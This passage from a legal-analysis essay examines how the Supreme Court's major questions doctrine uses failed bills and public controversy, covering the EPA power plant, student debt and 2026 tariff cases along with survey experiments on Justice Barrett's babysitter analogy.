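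Roberts's method would also have supported the EPA. The House passed a climate bill in 2009 and a bill against the EPA's power plant rules in 2014, and neither became law. If the first failure shows that Congress opposed cap-and-trade, the second should show that it accepted the EPA's plans. Dotson complains that the Court has ignored such evidence and has given lower courts no way to weigh it. Breyer had made the same objection in the tobacco case.

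Roberts left out the best evidence that Congress disliked the Clean Power Plan. In late 2015 both chambers passed a resolution disapproving of it, and President Obama vetoed the resolution. Unlike the Senate's vote on vaccines, this vote on the rule itself succeeded in both chambers. But the Congress that passed the resolution was elected in 2014, 44 years after section 111 became law, and because of the veto, the resolution did not change the statute. A court that gave the resolution legal weight would be overriding the veto without the required two-thirds of each chamber.

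### The money Congress did provide

Dotson thinks that if courts insist on studying later Congresses, they should look at what those Congresses enacted. Each year an agency has to send Congress a document explaining how it will spend the money it requests. Congress can then forbid the agency to spend anything on a particular project. Congress did this in six successive funding laws, beginning with fiscal year 1996, to stop the government from revising vehicle fuel economy standards.

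The Clean Power Plan went through three rounds of this process. For fiscal year 2013, the EPA asked for $1.9 million and the equivalent of about 14 full-time staff to develop greenhouse gas standards under section 111. The House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on using any money for such standards at power plants, but the full House never voted on it. The committee's leaders drafted another ban for 2014, and the committee approved one for 2015. Congress funded the agency in all three years without enacting a ban.

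By the last round, nobody could have missed the EPA's plan. The agency had published its proposal in June 2014, explicitly describing how companies could trade emissions allowances. Congress's funding laws for 2014 and 2015 did restrict the EPA's work on greenhouse gases from livestock, so members of Congress had thought about which climate rules to block. Dotson concludes that opposition in Congress to the power plant rule "never prevailed".

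This funding history is useful against Roberts because it shows how much depends on which records a judge consults, but it would be a poor guide to what section 111 means. A spending law that does not mention the power plant rule is an enacted law, but the ban left out of it is another failed proposal. Members who hated the rule may have voted for the money to avoid shutting down much of the government, or because they expected a veto. Dotson himself calls it "a fool's errand" to learn what one Congress intended from the acts of another, and claims only that the funding record is better evidence than the failed bills.

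Roberts quoted one budget document, the EPA's funding request for fiscal year 2016, to show that the agency was outside its expertise. In it, the EPA said that projecting trends in electricity transmission and storage required skills it had not traditionally needed. Roberts did not discuss how Congress had responded to the agency's earlier requests.

### How much one failure proves

Bills fail so often that the failure of any one of them carries little information. Members introduced nearly 18,000 bills and resolutions in 2021 and 2022, by Dotson's count, and Congress enacted 365 laws. About 98 percent of the measures therefore failed. (The total includes some resolutions that nobody meant to become law, so the rate for bills alone is a little lower.)

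The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose a judge has no idea whether Congress opposes a policy and puts the chance at 50 percent. The judge then learns that a bill to adopt the policy failed. Assume that a bill always fails if Congress opposes it on its merits. Assume also that a bill Congress does not oppose still fails 98 percent of the time, because no committee had room for it or something else was more urgent. The chance that Congress opposes the policy, given that the bill failed, is now:

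0.50 × 1 ÷ (0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.98) ≈ 0.505

The judge's estimate has risen from 50 percent to 50.5 percent. If 98 percent is instead the failure rate for all bills, whether or not Congress opposes them, the estimate rises to about 51 percent. Under the first assumption, four failures, as in Roberts's list, would raise the estimate to 52 percent if the failures were independent. They usually are not, because the same committee chair or group of senators can stop all four bills.

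A recorded defeat is evidence about one chamber in one year, and its strength depends on whether members had other reasons to vote against the bill. Suppose a judge starts out 50 percent confident that most members of a chamber oppose a policy. If the chamber votes the bill down 90 percent of the time when most members oppose the policy, and 10 percent of the time when they do not, a defeat raises the judge's confidence to 90 percent. But if the bill is 1,400 pages long and contains many other things to dislike, a chamber where most members do not oppose the policy might vote it down 40 percent of the time, and the same defeat would raise the judge's confidence to only about 69 percent.

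The 98 percent figure somewhat understates the strength of Roberts's best example, the 2009 cap-and-trade bill. Most failed bills never leave committee, and a bill that has passed the House is much more likely than most to become law. Suppose that half of such bills become law when the Senate has no objection to their substance. The failure of the 2009 bill would then raise the estimated probability that the Senate opposed its substance from 50 percent to 67 percent. This is real evidence, but only about the Senate. The House passed the bill, so the same record shows that one chamber of Congress supported cap-and-trade.

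So far the question has been whether Congress opposed a policy. Many bills on a subject can be good evidence on a separate question, whether Congress thinks the subject is important. Members have limited time and staff, so if dozens of them keep writing bills about power plant emissions, they probably think the subject matters, or at least think their voters do. The evidence is that they introduced the bills, so it doesn't matter whether the bills passed, or whether they were meant to help the EPA or stop it.

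### A veto for the minority

Even if a bill's failure showed that it lacked support, it would not show that most of Congress opposed it. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes out of 100, so 41 senators can use the filibuster to block a bill that 59 support. In either chamber, a committee chair can refuse to take up a bill, and Dotson notes that the reason may be policy, personal dislike or a crowded calendar. He argues that courts cannot treat one chair's refusal as the view of Congress.

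Law professors Jody Freeman and Matthew Stephenson, whose article *The Anti-Democratic Major Questions Doctrine* Dotson draws on, call legislative inaction a "weak proxy" for majorness. Dotson also takes from them the idea of a heckler's veto, in which a small group can defeat an agency's action in court by stirring up controversy over it, without having to win a vote or persuade the agency. Deacon and Litman make much the same complaint about controversy in general and extend it to the filibuster.

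When courts treat a failed bill as evidence that a question is major, a Senate minority can obtain much of the effect of repealing a statute it could never have repealed. Suppose that 59 senators and most of the House want an agency to regulate something, and that an old, broad statute seems to allow it. They introduce a bill to remove any doubt, and 41 senators block it. The agency regulates under the old statute anyway. A court then cites the failed bill as a sign that the question is major, requires clear authorization, and strikes the rule down. Congress can restore the power by passing a clear law, but the same 41 senators can block that law too.

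The supporters in this example would have done better not to introduce a bill, which is an odd result for a doctrine that is supposed to send large questions to Congress. A dispute over electric cars suggests that this could happen. In 2023, opponents of an EPA rule on vehicle emissions told a federal appeals court that lawmakers had "rejected" an electric vehicle mandate four times in five years. Dotson looked for the rejections and found bills that members had introduced in several Congresses, none of which had advanced in either chamber. The sponsors wanted more electric cars, but lawyers were using their bills to challenge a rule that would probably increase the number of electric cars.

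A bill may also fail because nobody expected it to pass. Members sponsor bills to start a discussion or to build a reputation for expertise. An opponent of an agency could even introduce a bill authorizing exactly what the agency plans to do, let it die, and cite its failure in court. Dotson does not report that anyone has done this, but he points out that a party or trade group would need very few allies in Congress to create a record of "rejected" legislation.

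Gorsuch would reply that minorities are supposed to have this kind of power. He wrote in his concurrence that the framers made legislation difficult partly to protect minorities, whose votes would "often decide the fate of proposed legislation". This is a good defense of the minority's power to stop a new law, but it doesn't explain why a blocked bill should count against an old law that already went through the same process. The filibuster also fits his argument less well than the two chambers and the veto do, because it comes from the Senate's rules and not from the Constitution.

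His account of the framers' design also makes it harder to use failed bills as he does. If minorities often decide what happens to legislation, a bill's failure often shows what a minority wanted.

### The wrong Congress

Courts had used failed bills before, and Krishnakumar (2024) compares the older practice with the new in *What the New Major Questions Doctrine Is Not*. Some scholars had suggested that the doctrine is a form of purposivism, the practice of reading a statute in light of the problem Congress passed it to solve. Krishnakumar replies that if so, it is not a good form, because good purposivism relies on evidence independent of the judge's own thinking, such as a statute's preamble, committee reports or newspapers from the time.

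Krishnakumar thinks the older major questions cases met this standard. In the tobacco case, O'Connor relied on the rejected bills and on testimony in which officials disclaimed authority over tobacco. In *King v. Burwell*, the 2015 case on health insurance, the Court used a Senate hearing and an actuarial report to learn about the state laws that Congress had been imitating. But in the cases on evictions, workplace vaccination, power plants and student debt, the Court looked at what a recent Congress had done or failed to do. She objects that this is the wrong Congress and that the Court reads too much into its failure to act.

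Her objection to the recent cases is sound, but they differ less from the tobacco case than she suggests. Seven of the eight bills that O'Connor cited came after the 1938 Act, so most of O'Connor's evidence also came from Congresses that had not written the statute. O'Connor's argument was stronger because Congress had enacted six laws while officials kept saying that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. In the cases on baseball and trading stamps, earlier court decisions gave similar support to the argument from inaction.

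For more than four decades the EPA had based its section 111 limits on measures that made individual plants run more cleanly, with one disputed exception for mercury. Roberts was entitled to give that practice weight. But the FDA had told Congress for decades that it lacked the power to regulate tobacco, and the EPA had no comparable record of disclaiming the power to shift generation. Kagan also wrote that no other law conflicted with the Clean Power Plan, and the majority did not dispute this. The failed climate bills therefore had much less other evidence to support them than the failed tobacco bills did.

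### The best case for Gorsuch's distinction

Gorsuch's footnote can withstand most of these objections, because they mainly concern using failed bills as evidence of what Congress wanted or what a statute means. He claims to use failed bills only to show that a question is important.

Courts can use evidence for one purpose and not another. A judge may let a jury consider a witness's old fraud conviction only in deciding whether to believe the witness. Gorsuch treats failed bills in a similar way, as evidence that a question is major but not as evidence of whether Congress has clearly authorized an agency's action. He lists four kinds of evidence for that second question, including the age of the statute and the agency's past readings of it, and failed bills are not among them.

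He also has a fair reply to Kagan, who uses evidence from outside the statute herself. She accepts that courts may ask whether an action matches the agency's expertise. To show that the Clean Power Plan was "not so big", she points out that the industry met the plan's target without it. The industry did so more than 40 years after Congress wrote section 111. If later events can show that a rule is minor, they can presumably also show that a rule is major.

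The objection that judges cite only the failed bills that suit them is also much weaker if the bills show only that Congress cares about a subject. The bills to block the EPA would then support the same conclusion as the climate bills. Nor would it matter whether a minority killed the climate bills, since a subject is plainly important when 59 senators want to act on it and 41 are determined to stop them.

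This position is respectable but narrower than what either Gorsuch or Roberts wrote. If the bills matter only because members introduced them, a court has no reason to say that Congress "rejected" anything. It would also have to drop Gorsuch's suggestion that the agency was getting around Congress. If section 111 already gave the EPA the power it claimed, the agency was carrying out a law Congress had passed, whatever happened to the later bills. A court cannot know whether section 111 gave that power until it has interpreted the statute, so it cannot use the answer to decide how strictly to interpret it.

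The footnote's description of what the Court had done is also doubtful. In the tobacco case, O'Connor treated the rejected bills as evidence of what the law provided, despite her disclaimer. In *West Virginia*, Roberts supported his passage on the failed climate bills by citing *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), where the Court took an agency's failure to get a power from Congress as further reason to think the agency had never had it. That is an argument about what the statute means, and Gorsuch joined Roberts's opinion, which relied on it.

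The distinction also works only if the doctrine protects the separation of powers, as Gorsuch believes. It does not support Barrett's version, which depends on what a statute's words conveyed when Congress enacted them.

Even on Gorsuch's view, evidence that a question is major can change the outcome. When the agency's reading of a statute is the best one but not clearly correct, the agency will lose if failed bills persuade the judge that the question is major, even though the bills have not changed what the judge thinks the statute means.

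The four failed bills did not decide whether the Clean Power Plan was major, at least for the six Justices in the majority, and Roberts's argument would have been nearly as strong without them. A rule meant to change how the whole country generates electricity would have been major on almost any test the Court has used, and Gorsuch called it "a relatively easy case". The majority and Kagan did disagree about the plan's size. Roberts cited a projection that it would reduce the country's output by at least a trillion dollars by 2040. Kagan replied that this was a few tenths of a percent, and that the EPA expected benefits several times larger than the costs.

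## Student debt relief: eighty bills, a press conference and the defence from context

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a year after the power plant ruling, the Court held 6–3 that the Secretary of Education could not cancel about $430 billion in student debt. Chief Justice Roberts again cited failed bills, and this time also cited a newspaper article and a remark by the Speaker of the House at a press conference. In the same case, Justice Barrett gave the doctrine its best-known defense by comparing Congress to a parent who leaves the children with a babysitter.

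### What "waive or modify" allows

The government relied on the HEROES Act of 2003. In a war or national emergency, the Act lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" any legal provision that applies to federal student aid, so that the people affected are not worse off financially in relation to that aid. The Trump and Biden administrations both used it during the pandemic to pause loan repayments and interest.

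In August 2022 the Biden administration announced that it would end the pause and cancel part of what many borrowers owed. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Invalidates Student Loan Cancellation Policy Under the HEROES Act* (2023) sets out the terms. Borrowers could have up to $10,000 canceled if their income in 2020 or 2021 was below $125,000, or below $250,000 for married couples who filed taxes jointly. The limit rose to $20,000 for eligible borrowers who had ever received a Pell Grant, which goes to students in financial need. The Department of Education feared that many borrowers would default once repayments resumed. It expected the plan to cost $379 billion, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $400 billion. No Secretary of Education had used the HEROES Act to cancel loan balances before.

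Existing law let the Secretary discharge a loan in a few situations, such as when the borrower died, became disabled or went bankrupt, or when the borrower's school closed. The department said it was waiving those conditions and then modifying the provisions to add its own limits on income and loan type.

Roberts held that the words did not authorize the department's plan. He reasoned that to "modify" something is to change it moderately, whereas the department had created a "novel and fundamentally different" program. Earlier waivers had simply lifted a requirement, such as the rule that a student must ask for a leave of absence in writing. If the Secretary could combine the two powers as the department proposed, he could replace any part of the student aid laws with something new.

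Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson. She would have dismissed the case because the majority relied only on harm to a loan company that Missouri had created but that was legally and financially separate from the state. She also objected that the majority had interpreted the statute's words "waive" and "modify" separately. Together they let the Secretary eliminate a requirement or adjust it slightly, and she doubted that Congress would have allowed both but nothing in between. She thought Congress had chosen broad words because it could not know what the next emergency would require.

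Kagan's point about the two verbs makes Roberts's narrow reading of "modify" less natural than it first looks. Roberts's best reply is that the plan replaced the old conditions of death, disability and bankruptcy with an income limit instead of relaxing them, which looks more like a new provision than a change to an old one. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about this without considering politics.

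### What each piece of political evidence could show

After rejecting the government's reading, Roberts turned to the major questions doctrine. He rejected the argument that the doctrine has less force when the government provides benefits than when it regulates. He then cited the plan's size and novelty, along with four pieces of evidence that the country was arguing about student debt.

Roberts cited, among other things, the more than 80 student loan bills that Congress had considered in 2019 and 2020. The number is good evidence that members cared about the subject, but it covers student loan legislation in general, and Roberts did not say how many of the bills would have canceled debt on anything like the scale of Biden's plan. Baum (2026) points out in *The Major Questions Doctrine and Post-Enactment Legislative History* that the bills came long after the HEROES Act and before Biden's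 plan, so they cannot show what the Act's drafters thought or how Congress reacted to the plan.

Roberts also cited two resolutions, from 2020 and 2021, that called on the President to cancel student debt by executive action. Neither reached a vote. They are odd evidence against the government, because a senator who calls on the President to do something presumably believes that he has the power to do it. The resolutions could not have changed that power, whether they passed or failed.

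The *Washington Post* article appeared a week after the administration announced the plan and described the questions raised by debt cancellation as "personal and emotionally charged". Nobody denied that there was a public argument in 2022, and the article is good evidence of it.

The remaining item was a remark by Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, in July 2021. She told reporters that the President could postpone student debt payments but did not have the power to forgive the debt. A CBS News story, *Congressional Democrats at odds over President Biden's power to cancel student loan debt*, reported that some fellow Democrats disagreed with her, while Biden was under pressure to cancel $50,000 per borrower. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was one Democrat who disagreed. According to Fortune's *Where Democratic leadership in Congress stands on student loan forgiveness*,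 he said Biden could cancel student debt with "the flick of a pen".

Roberts quoted only Pelosi. If he wanted to show that the question was controversial, he would have done better to quote the Senate leader too, since the two disagreed even though they belonged to the same party. Pelosi's remark on its own is an opinion about whether the President had the power, which was the legal question the Court had to decide. It is not evidence of how important that question was, so it fits badly with Gorsuch's claim in *West Virginia* that the Court uses such material only to decide whether a question is major.

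A Speaker has an interest in insisting that large decisions belong to Congress, and a former chief of staff has described Pelosi as a defender of the House as an institution. That is a reason to discount her remark, though one might still give it some weight because politicians rarely understate the powers of a President from their own party. Baum adds that Pelosi had not sponsored the HEROES Act and was speaking 18 years after it passed. The Court has traditionally distrusted even what a bill's sponsor puts in the Congressional Record soon after enactment. Pelosi later praised the plan, after Justice Department lawyers concluded it was lawful.

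Roberts did connect the controversy to the Congress of 2003 in one respect, by contrasting the "sharp debates" over the plan with the unanimity behind the HEROES Act. He concluded that Congress had not passed the Act "with such power in mind". His reasoning seems to be that someone would have objected in 2003 if anyone had noticed a power to cancel hundreds of billions of dollars in debt.

This is a better use of controversy than most in the earlier cases, because it concerns the Congress that wrote the law. It holds only if mass cancellation would have been as divisive in 2003 as in 2022, which is likely but not certain. Even then, it shows only that legislators did not foresee this use of the Act, and textualists do not usually treat that as a reason to narrow a statute. Roberts had joined the majority in *Bostock*, which applied the Civil Rights Act to gay and transgender workers in a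 way its drafters almost certainly never imagined.

Roberts also used the phrase from the Oregon case to describe the decisions that belong to Congress. Kennedy had used it to help show that assisted suicide was important. In *West Virginia*, Roberts had written that a decision of such "magnitude and consequence" rests with Congress or with an agency to which Congress has clearly delegated it. *Student Loan Relief Denied in 6-3 Decision by the Supreme Court*, a summary by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, quotes the version in *Nebraska*, where he added the words "on a matter of earnest and profound debate across the country".

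Kagan drew the opposite lesson from the political controversy. She thought Congress and the President are supposed to make policy judgments, and that a court that refuses to respect a broad delegation becomes "the arbiter—indeed, the maker—of national policy". She also noted that student loans are the Education Department's ordinary business, so this case lacked the mismatch between agency and subject that had troubled the Court in the vaccine and power plant cases.

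### Did majorness decide the merits?

Baum argues that *Nebraska* undermines Gorsuch's distinction. Roberts spent several pages on whether the question was major and a single paragraph on whether Congress had clearly authorized the plan. In that paragraph he wrote that "as we have already shown" the Act did not authorize it. Baum infers from this that Roberts used all his evidence of majorness, including the failed bills, to interpret the statute.

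The rest of Roberts's sentence supports the opposite conclusion. He writes that the Act provides no authorization "even when examined using the ordinary tools of statutory interpretation", which refers to his earlier discussion of "waive" and "modify". That discussion does not mention the failed bills. His paragraph on authorization was short because he had already interpreted the text. *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (Tobia, Walters and Slocum, 2024) quotes a footnote in which Roberts wrote that "statutory text alone" resolved the case and that the doctrine was an additional ground. Barrett likewise thought that the doctrine reinforced the result but was not necessary to it.

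By the Court's own account, the 80 bills and the press conference did not decide *Nebraska*. The Justices may have read "modify" more narrowly because the plan was so large, but its size would have been just as obvious without Pelosi's press conference.

Baum has a stronger case against how Roberts discussed importance. Whether Congress passed the Act with a certain power in mind is a question about the Act, but Roberts answered it partly with debates from the 2020s, in the part of the opinion that was supposed to establish only that the question was major. Baum's general worry is also justified in cases where the Court's decision does not also rest on a separate textual holding. Between 2021 and 2023 the government lost every case in which a majority found the question major, so evidence about whether a question is major can easily settle the outcome.

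In 2025 a federal appeals court observed that the Supreme Court gives little weight to later legislative history outside major questions cases, but has never clearly ruled out considering it in those cases.

### Barrett's babysitter

Barrett joined Roberts's opinion and wrote a solo concurrence to show that a textualist can accept the doctrine. She conceded that the doctrine "should give a textualist pause" if it required judges to reject the best reading of a statute to protect some constitutional value. But she argued that it helps judges find the best reading, because people always understand words in context.

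Barrett gave the example of a parent who hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter drives the children to an amusement park, where they spend two days on roller coasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett allowed that the trip might be consistent with the instruction "in a literal sense", but she thought it highly doubtful that it fit a reasonable understanding of the parent's words. Permission to spend money on fun normally covers a visit to the local ice cream parlor or movie theater, and a parent willing to approve a trip that big would have said so more clearly.

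The parent would not necessarily have to mention the trip. Barrett listed several facts that might change the answer:

- The parent left tickets to the amusement park on the counter.
- The parent showed the babysitter where the suitcases were.
- The parent mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend's entertainment.
- The babysitter had taken the children on such trips before.
- The babysitter was their grandparent.

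Barrett thought courts should read statutes the same way. Congress is the principal and the agency is its agent, and a reader expects Congress to be clearer when it hands over a power of great economic and political significance. That clarity can come from context as well as specific words.

Capozzi (2025) and a contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, also defend the doctrine as reflecting what readers expect.

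### Can a later controversy be context?

The babysitter could know all five of Barrett's facts when the parent leaves, and the same can be true of a quarrel. If the babysitter knows that the family has been fighting for months about whether the children are old enough for amusement parks, an instruction to have fun probably does not mean that the parent has decided to let them go to one. The equivalent for the HEROES Act would be a dispute in 2003 over mass cancellation of student debt, but all of Roberts's evidence of controversy dates from 2019 or later.

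Agency law might seem to leave room for later events. Barrett cited a section of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law on people who act for others. That section measures an agent's authority by what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want "when the agent determines how to act". So if the parent calls on Saturday morning and mentions that she hates amusement parks, the babysitter should cancel the trip, whatever the instruction meant on Friday.

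The comparison with Congress fails here because a parent can narrow an instruction with a phone call, and the user of an AI agent can do so with a message, but Congress has to pass a law. Most of the people in the student debt dispute were also not the principal. Pelosi was one member of the House, and the resolutions never got the support of either chamber. The argument in the newspapers was more like the neighbors disagreeing about amusement parks than a call from the parent.

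Barrett defended the Court's use of later events in the tobacco decision, but she did not defend the use of Pelosi's remark or the 80 bills. She acknowledged that what an agency does after a law passes cannot control the law's meaning, but thought that many years without an agency using a power may be a clue that Congress never granted it.

Baum replies that an agency's silence is as ambiguous as Congress's, because the agency may lack the power or may have had no occasion to use it. Until 2020 the federal government had never declared every state a disaster area at once, so earlier Secretaries had no comparable reason to cancel loans nationwide. Baum adds that an agency's early practice is informative mainly when its officials helped to draft the statute, which the Court has not tried to establish in major questions cases. Barrett's clue may be useful evidence in the tobacco case, where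 the FDA had explained its silence to Congress, but it is much weaker evidence here.

### Asking people about the babysitter

Barrett presented her example as common sense, so a survey can test it. Tobia and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through the online survey platform Prolific and analyzed the answers of the 475 who passed their attention checks. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

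Participants read about a parent who hires a babysitter for two days and one night. The parent hands over a credit card and tells the babysitter to use it "to make sure the kids have fun this weekend". The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five endings. They asked whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and how reasonable the babysitter's response was on a scale from 1 to 7. After critics objected to parts of the design, the researchers recruited another 500 people, ran the experiment again, and analyzed the answers from 445 of them.

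| What the babysitter did | Violated the instruction, original study | Violated the instruction, follow-up | Average reasonableness, original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a movie to watch together | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played cards with the children and spent nothing | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took them to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |
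| Rented a movie that only the babysitter watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |

(The article's text gives 85 percent, not 89, for the last figure in the original study.)

Only 8 percent of participants thought that the amusement park trip violated the instruction, but most objected when the babysitter spent the money on himself. Nearly half thought that a babysitter who spent nothing had violated it, even though the children had fun. Tobia and colleagues suggest that if courts follow ordinary people's understanding of delegation, they might worry more about agencies that do too little.

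Wurman and another law professor, Josh Blackman, had proposed asking parents. In the follow-up, 7 percent of parents and 10 percent of people who had hired a babysitter thought the trip violated the instruction. These groups were small, averaging about 34 parents and fewer than 20 babysitter-hirers for each ending, but their answers show no sign of the strong disagreement that Barrett's argument would need.

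Wurman also objected that people may take "violated" too literally, since the babysitter did use the card and the children did have fun. The researchers therefore added two questions to the follow-up. Eighty-five percent said the instruction authorized the trip, but only 57 percent said an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow it.

That last result is the most favorable to Barrett, and it comes from the question closest to her claim about how a reasonable person would take the parent's words. More than four in ten participants agreed with her. Tobia and colleagues answer that people may not picture an "ordinary reasonable interpreter" as someone who sticks to the text, and that a majority still disagreed with her. But Barrett argues that a good textualist reads as a reasonable person would, so she need not accept that the other questions are better.

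A few features of the experiment may also have made people more lenient. Barrett's parent hands over a card and mentions fun, but the parent in the experiment expressly tells the babysitter to use the card. Every version ended by reporting that the children had fun, so participants judged the trip knowing how it turned out. 90 percent of the original participants said that the alligator was consistent with the instruction, even though on average they rated it unreasonable. Their answers about whether the instruction was violated correlated more closely with their view of its literal meaning (0.67) than with their view of its purpose (0.49).

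The simplest explanation is that people distinguish between exceeding an instruction and carrying it out foolishly. This distinction is a problem for Barrett's argument, because she infers from the premise that a trip is not a reasonable response that the parent did not authorize it. A judge can likewise think canceling $430 billion in debt is a terrible response to the pandemic without concluding that the Secretary lacks the power to do it.

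The same researchers tested Wurman's argument that people demand more clarity when more is at stake. They used an example from philosophy in which Bob plans to deposit money on Saturday because he saw the bank open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. For some of the 469 participants, little depended on the deposit, while for others, an important check would fail if the money did not arrive by Monday. Raising the stakes reduced, from 95 to 86 percent, the share who agreed that Bob knew the bank would be open.

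Participants then read one of four statements of the bank's opening hours, some clearer than others, and said whether it was clear about Saturday. The stakes made no significant difference to their answers, either here or in a follow-up where the researchers asked whether the statement was clear to Bob. With about 60 people for each combination of stakes and statement, the study could have missed a modest effect, and a bounced check matters much less than a national program. But defenders of the doctrine chose these examples, and the results give the doctrine little support.

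Neither experiment tested controversy. Nobody told the participants that people were arguing about amusement parks, and being told so might have changed how they read the instruction. The researchers also leave open whether a babysitter is a good model for a government agency. Their results do not affect Gorsuch's version of the doctrine, which does not depend on how ordinary people talk.

### A tool that only removes power

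The political evidence in *Nebraska* may matter more for how presidents and members of Congress behave in future than for how the case came out. Baum thinks citing it will make them behave worse.

Part of the complaint is that, in major questions cases, later congressional activity can only count against the executive. Courts once used such evidence mainly to leave things as they were, which sometimes helped the executive. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), for example, the Court upheld the Secretary of State's power to restrict where Americans could travel. Congress had passed a new passport law in 1952 without changing the broad power that the executive had by then claimed for 26 years. Baum sees no principled reason to let Congress act without passing a law when it wants the President to do less, but not when it wants him to do more.

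Gorsuch would probably accept the asymmetry, since he believes that the Constitution makes laws difficult to pass to protect liberty. Baum answers that this view treats a preference for small government as if it were in the Constitution. Wurman's point that agencies must show their authority is a more modest defense, but it determines only who loses when the evidence is balanced. It doesn't justify a court's counting the failed bills on one side alone.

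Baum concedes that courts might do some good by paying attention to signals from Congress. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a dam that threatened an endangered fish, although Congress had kept funding the dam. Congress then had to spend time passing an exemption so the project could go ahead. But the episode also shows that Congress can respond with a law when it strongly disagrees with a ruling.

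### Bills that are not meant to pass

Senator Olympia Snowe complained that many bills exist only to make a party look productive or to embarrass its opponents. Baum considers whether it would be good for courts to discourage such bills, but thinks they have some value. A leader can propose an extreme bill to satisfy the party's most committed voters before accepting a compromise. A vote on a doomed bill can show the public which party is blocking a measure, and it puts members on record. In one study Baum cites, members' votes on symbolic bills closely matched their votes on real ones.

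The dispute over electric cars showed that when members propose such bills and fail, their opponents can cite the failures in court. That risk is probably too small to change their behaviour much. Another study that Baum cites suggests that voters reward members who advance symbolic bills. The reward comes at the next election, while any harm depends on a lawsuit that may never happen. One more bill also makes no difference when the Court is counting to 80. A party leader has more reason to be careful, because a court might quote what they say. After *Nebraska*, a Speaker who doubts the legal authority of a President from the same party would be wise to say so in private, and the public would then hear less of a debate that it has good reason to hear.

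### Should a President who loses in Congress act alone?

Baum worries most that presidents will stop asking Congress first. If a court can treat a failed request as evidence that the President lacks the power, he may do better not to make one. Recent presidents have often tried to pass a law and turned to their existing powers only when that failed. President Obama did this in 2011 when his jobs bill stalled, telling an audience in Las Vegas, "Where they won't act, I will." In 2012 he protected some young immigrants from deportation after Congress had failed to pass the DREAM Act. In his first term, President Trump redirected money to a border wall after Congress gave him less than he had requested. President Biden acted alone on evictions and clean energy when his proposals stalled.

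Baum thinks this may already be happening. In his first term, Trump sought Congress's approval to merge the Education and Labor Departments. In his second, he ordered the closure of the Education Department himself and moved many of its responsibilities to other agencies by agreement. He also once asked Congress for broader power over tariffs, but later imposed them under an old statute.

These examples fit Baum's theory, but they are weak evidence that the doctrine caused the change. Presidents have other reasons to avoid Congress, such as speed and the difficulty of finding 60 votes in the Senate. A podcast that Baum quotes suggests that Trump simply prefers to govern by executive order. Stronger evidence would be cases in which a White House decided not to send a bill to Congress because its lawyers feared that a court would cite the bill's defeat.

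Supporters of the doctrine could reply to Baum that a President who asks Congress for a power and is refused should not take it anyway, and that courts are right to hold the refusal against him.

Baum answers that this describes the requests too generally. Obama's executive actions on the economy in 2011 were not the jobs program he had asked Congress to pass, and Trump used existing statutes to move money that Congress had already approved. A President who fails to get one power may still have another that deals with the same problem.

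That seems right as a matter of law. If the HEROES Act had authorized debt cancellation, Congress would not have taken that authority away from Biden by declining to cancel the debt itself. The reply is stronger when a President asks for a power he later claims to have had all along, because the request may be a sign that his own lawyers doubted he had it. But in that case the useful evidence comes from what the executive branch said about its authority, as it did when the FDA disclaimed power over tobacco, and the bill's failure adds little.

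Hours after the *Nebraska* ruling, the Biden administration announced that it would consider canceling student loans under a different statute, the Higher Education Act. Republicans controlled the House by then, so Congress was not going to pass a new law, regardless of what the Court had said about earlier bills.

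## The 2026 tariff ruling: a test of whether the doctrine is partisan

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* was the first case in which the Supreme Court considered the modern major questions doctrine in a challenge to a Republican president's policy. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that President Trump had no authority to impose tariffs that were central to his foreign policy.

### An emergency power over imports

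Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act allows a President who declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among many other powers over such property. The Act does not mention tariffs or duties, and no earlier President had used it to impose any.

In early 2025 Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. For the first, he imposed tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. For the second, he imposed a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. He then changed the rates repeatedly, and at one point the total tariff on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to Levin's essay *The Tariff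 Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued.

All six Justices in the majority joined Chief Justice Roberts's reading of the text. Roberts observed that the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it says so and adds limits, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days.

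Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the opinion in which Roberts applied the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan, writing for herself and Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the government lost on an ordinary reading of the statute. She counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the key provision, which combine to make 99 possible powers, and found that, leaving aside the disputed power, none of them involves raising revenue.

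Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about the doctrine they had both applied. Gorsuch argued that Barrett's babysitter needs clear permission for the amusement park only because she is acting for someone else. He said the same trip might be fine if one parent had left the children with the other. Barrett answered that the Constitution is already part of the context in which people read statutes.

### Public debate and failed bills in the seven opinions

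Roberts wrote that the tariffs had great "economic and political significance", but his evidence was economic and came from the government's own brief. The government had said that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that the resulting trade deals could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts compared these figures with the $430 billion at stake in the student debt case. No Justice argued that the tariffs were a major question because people disagreed about them or because a bill had failed.

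| Opinion | Public debate | Failed or rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts (main opinion) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Gorsuch (concurring) | Not cited | A 1790s proposal to let the President establish postal routes, on what the Constitution allows |
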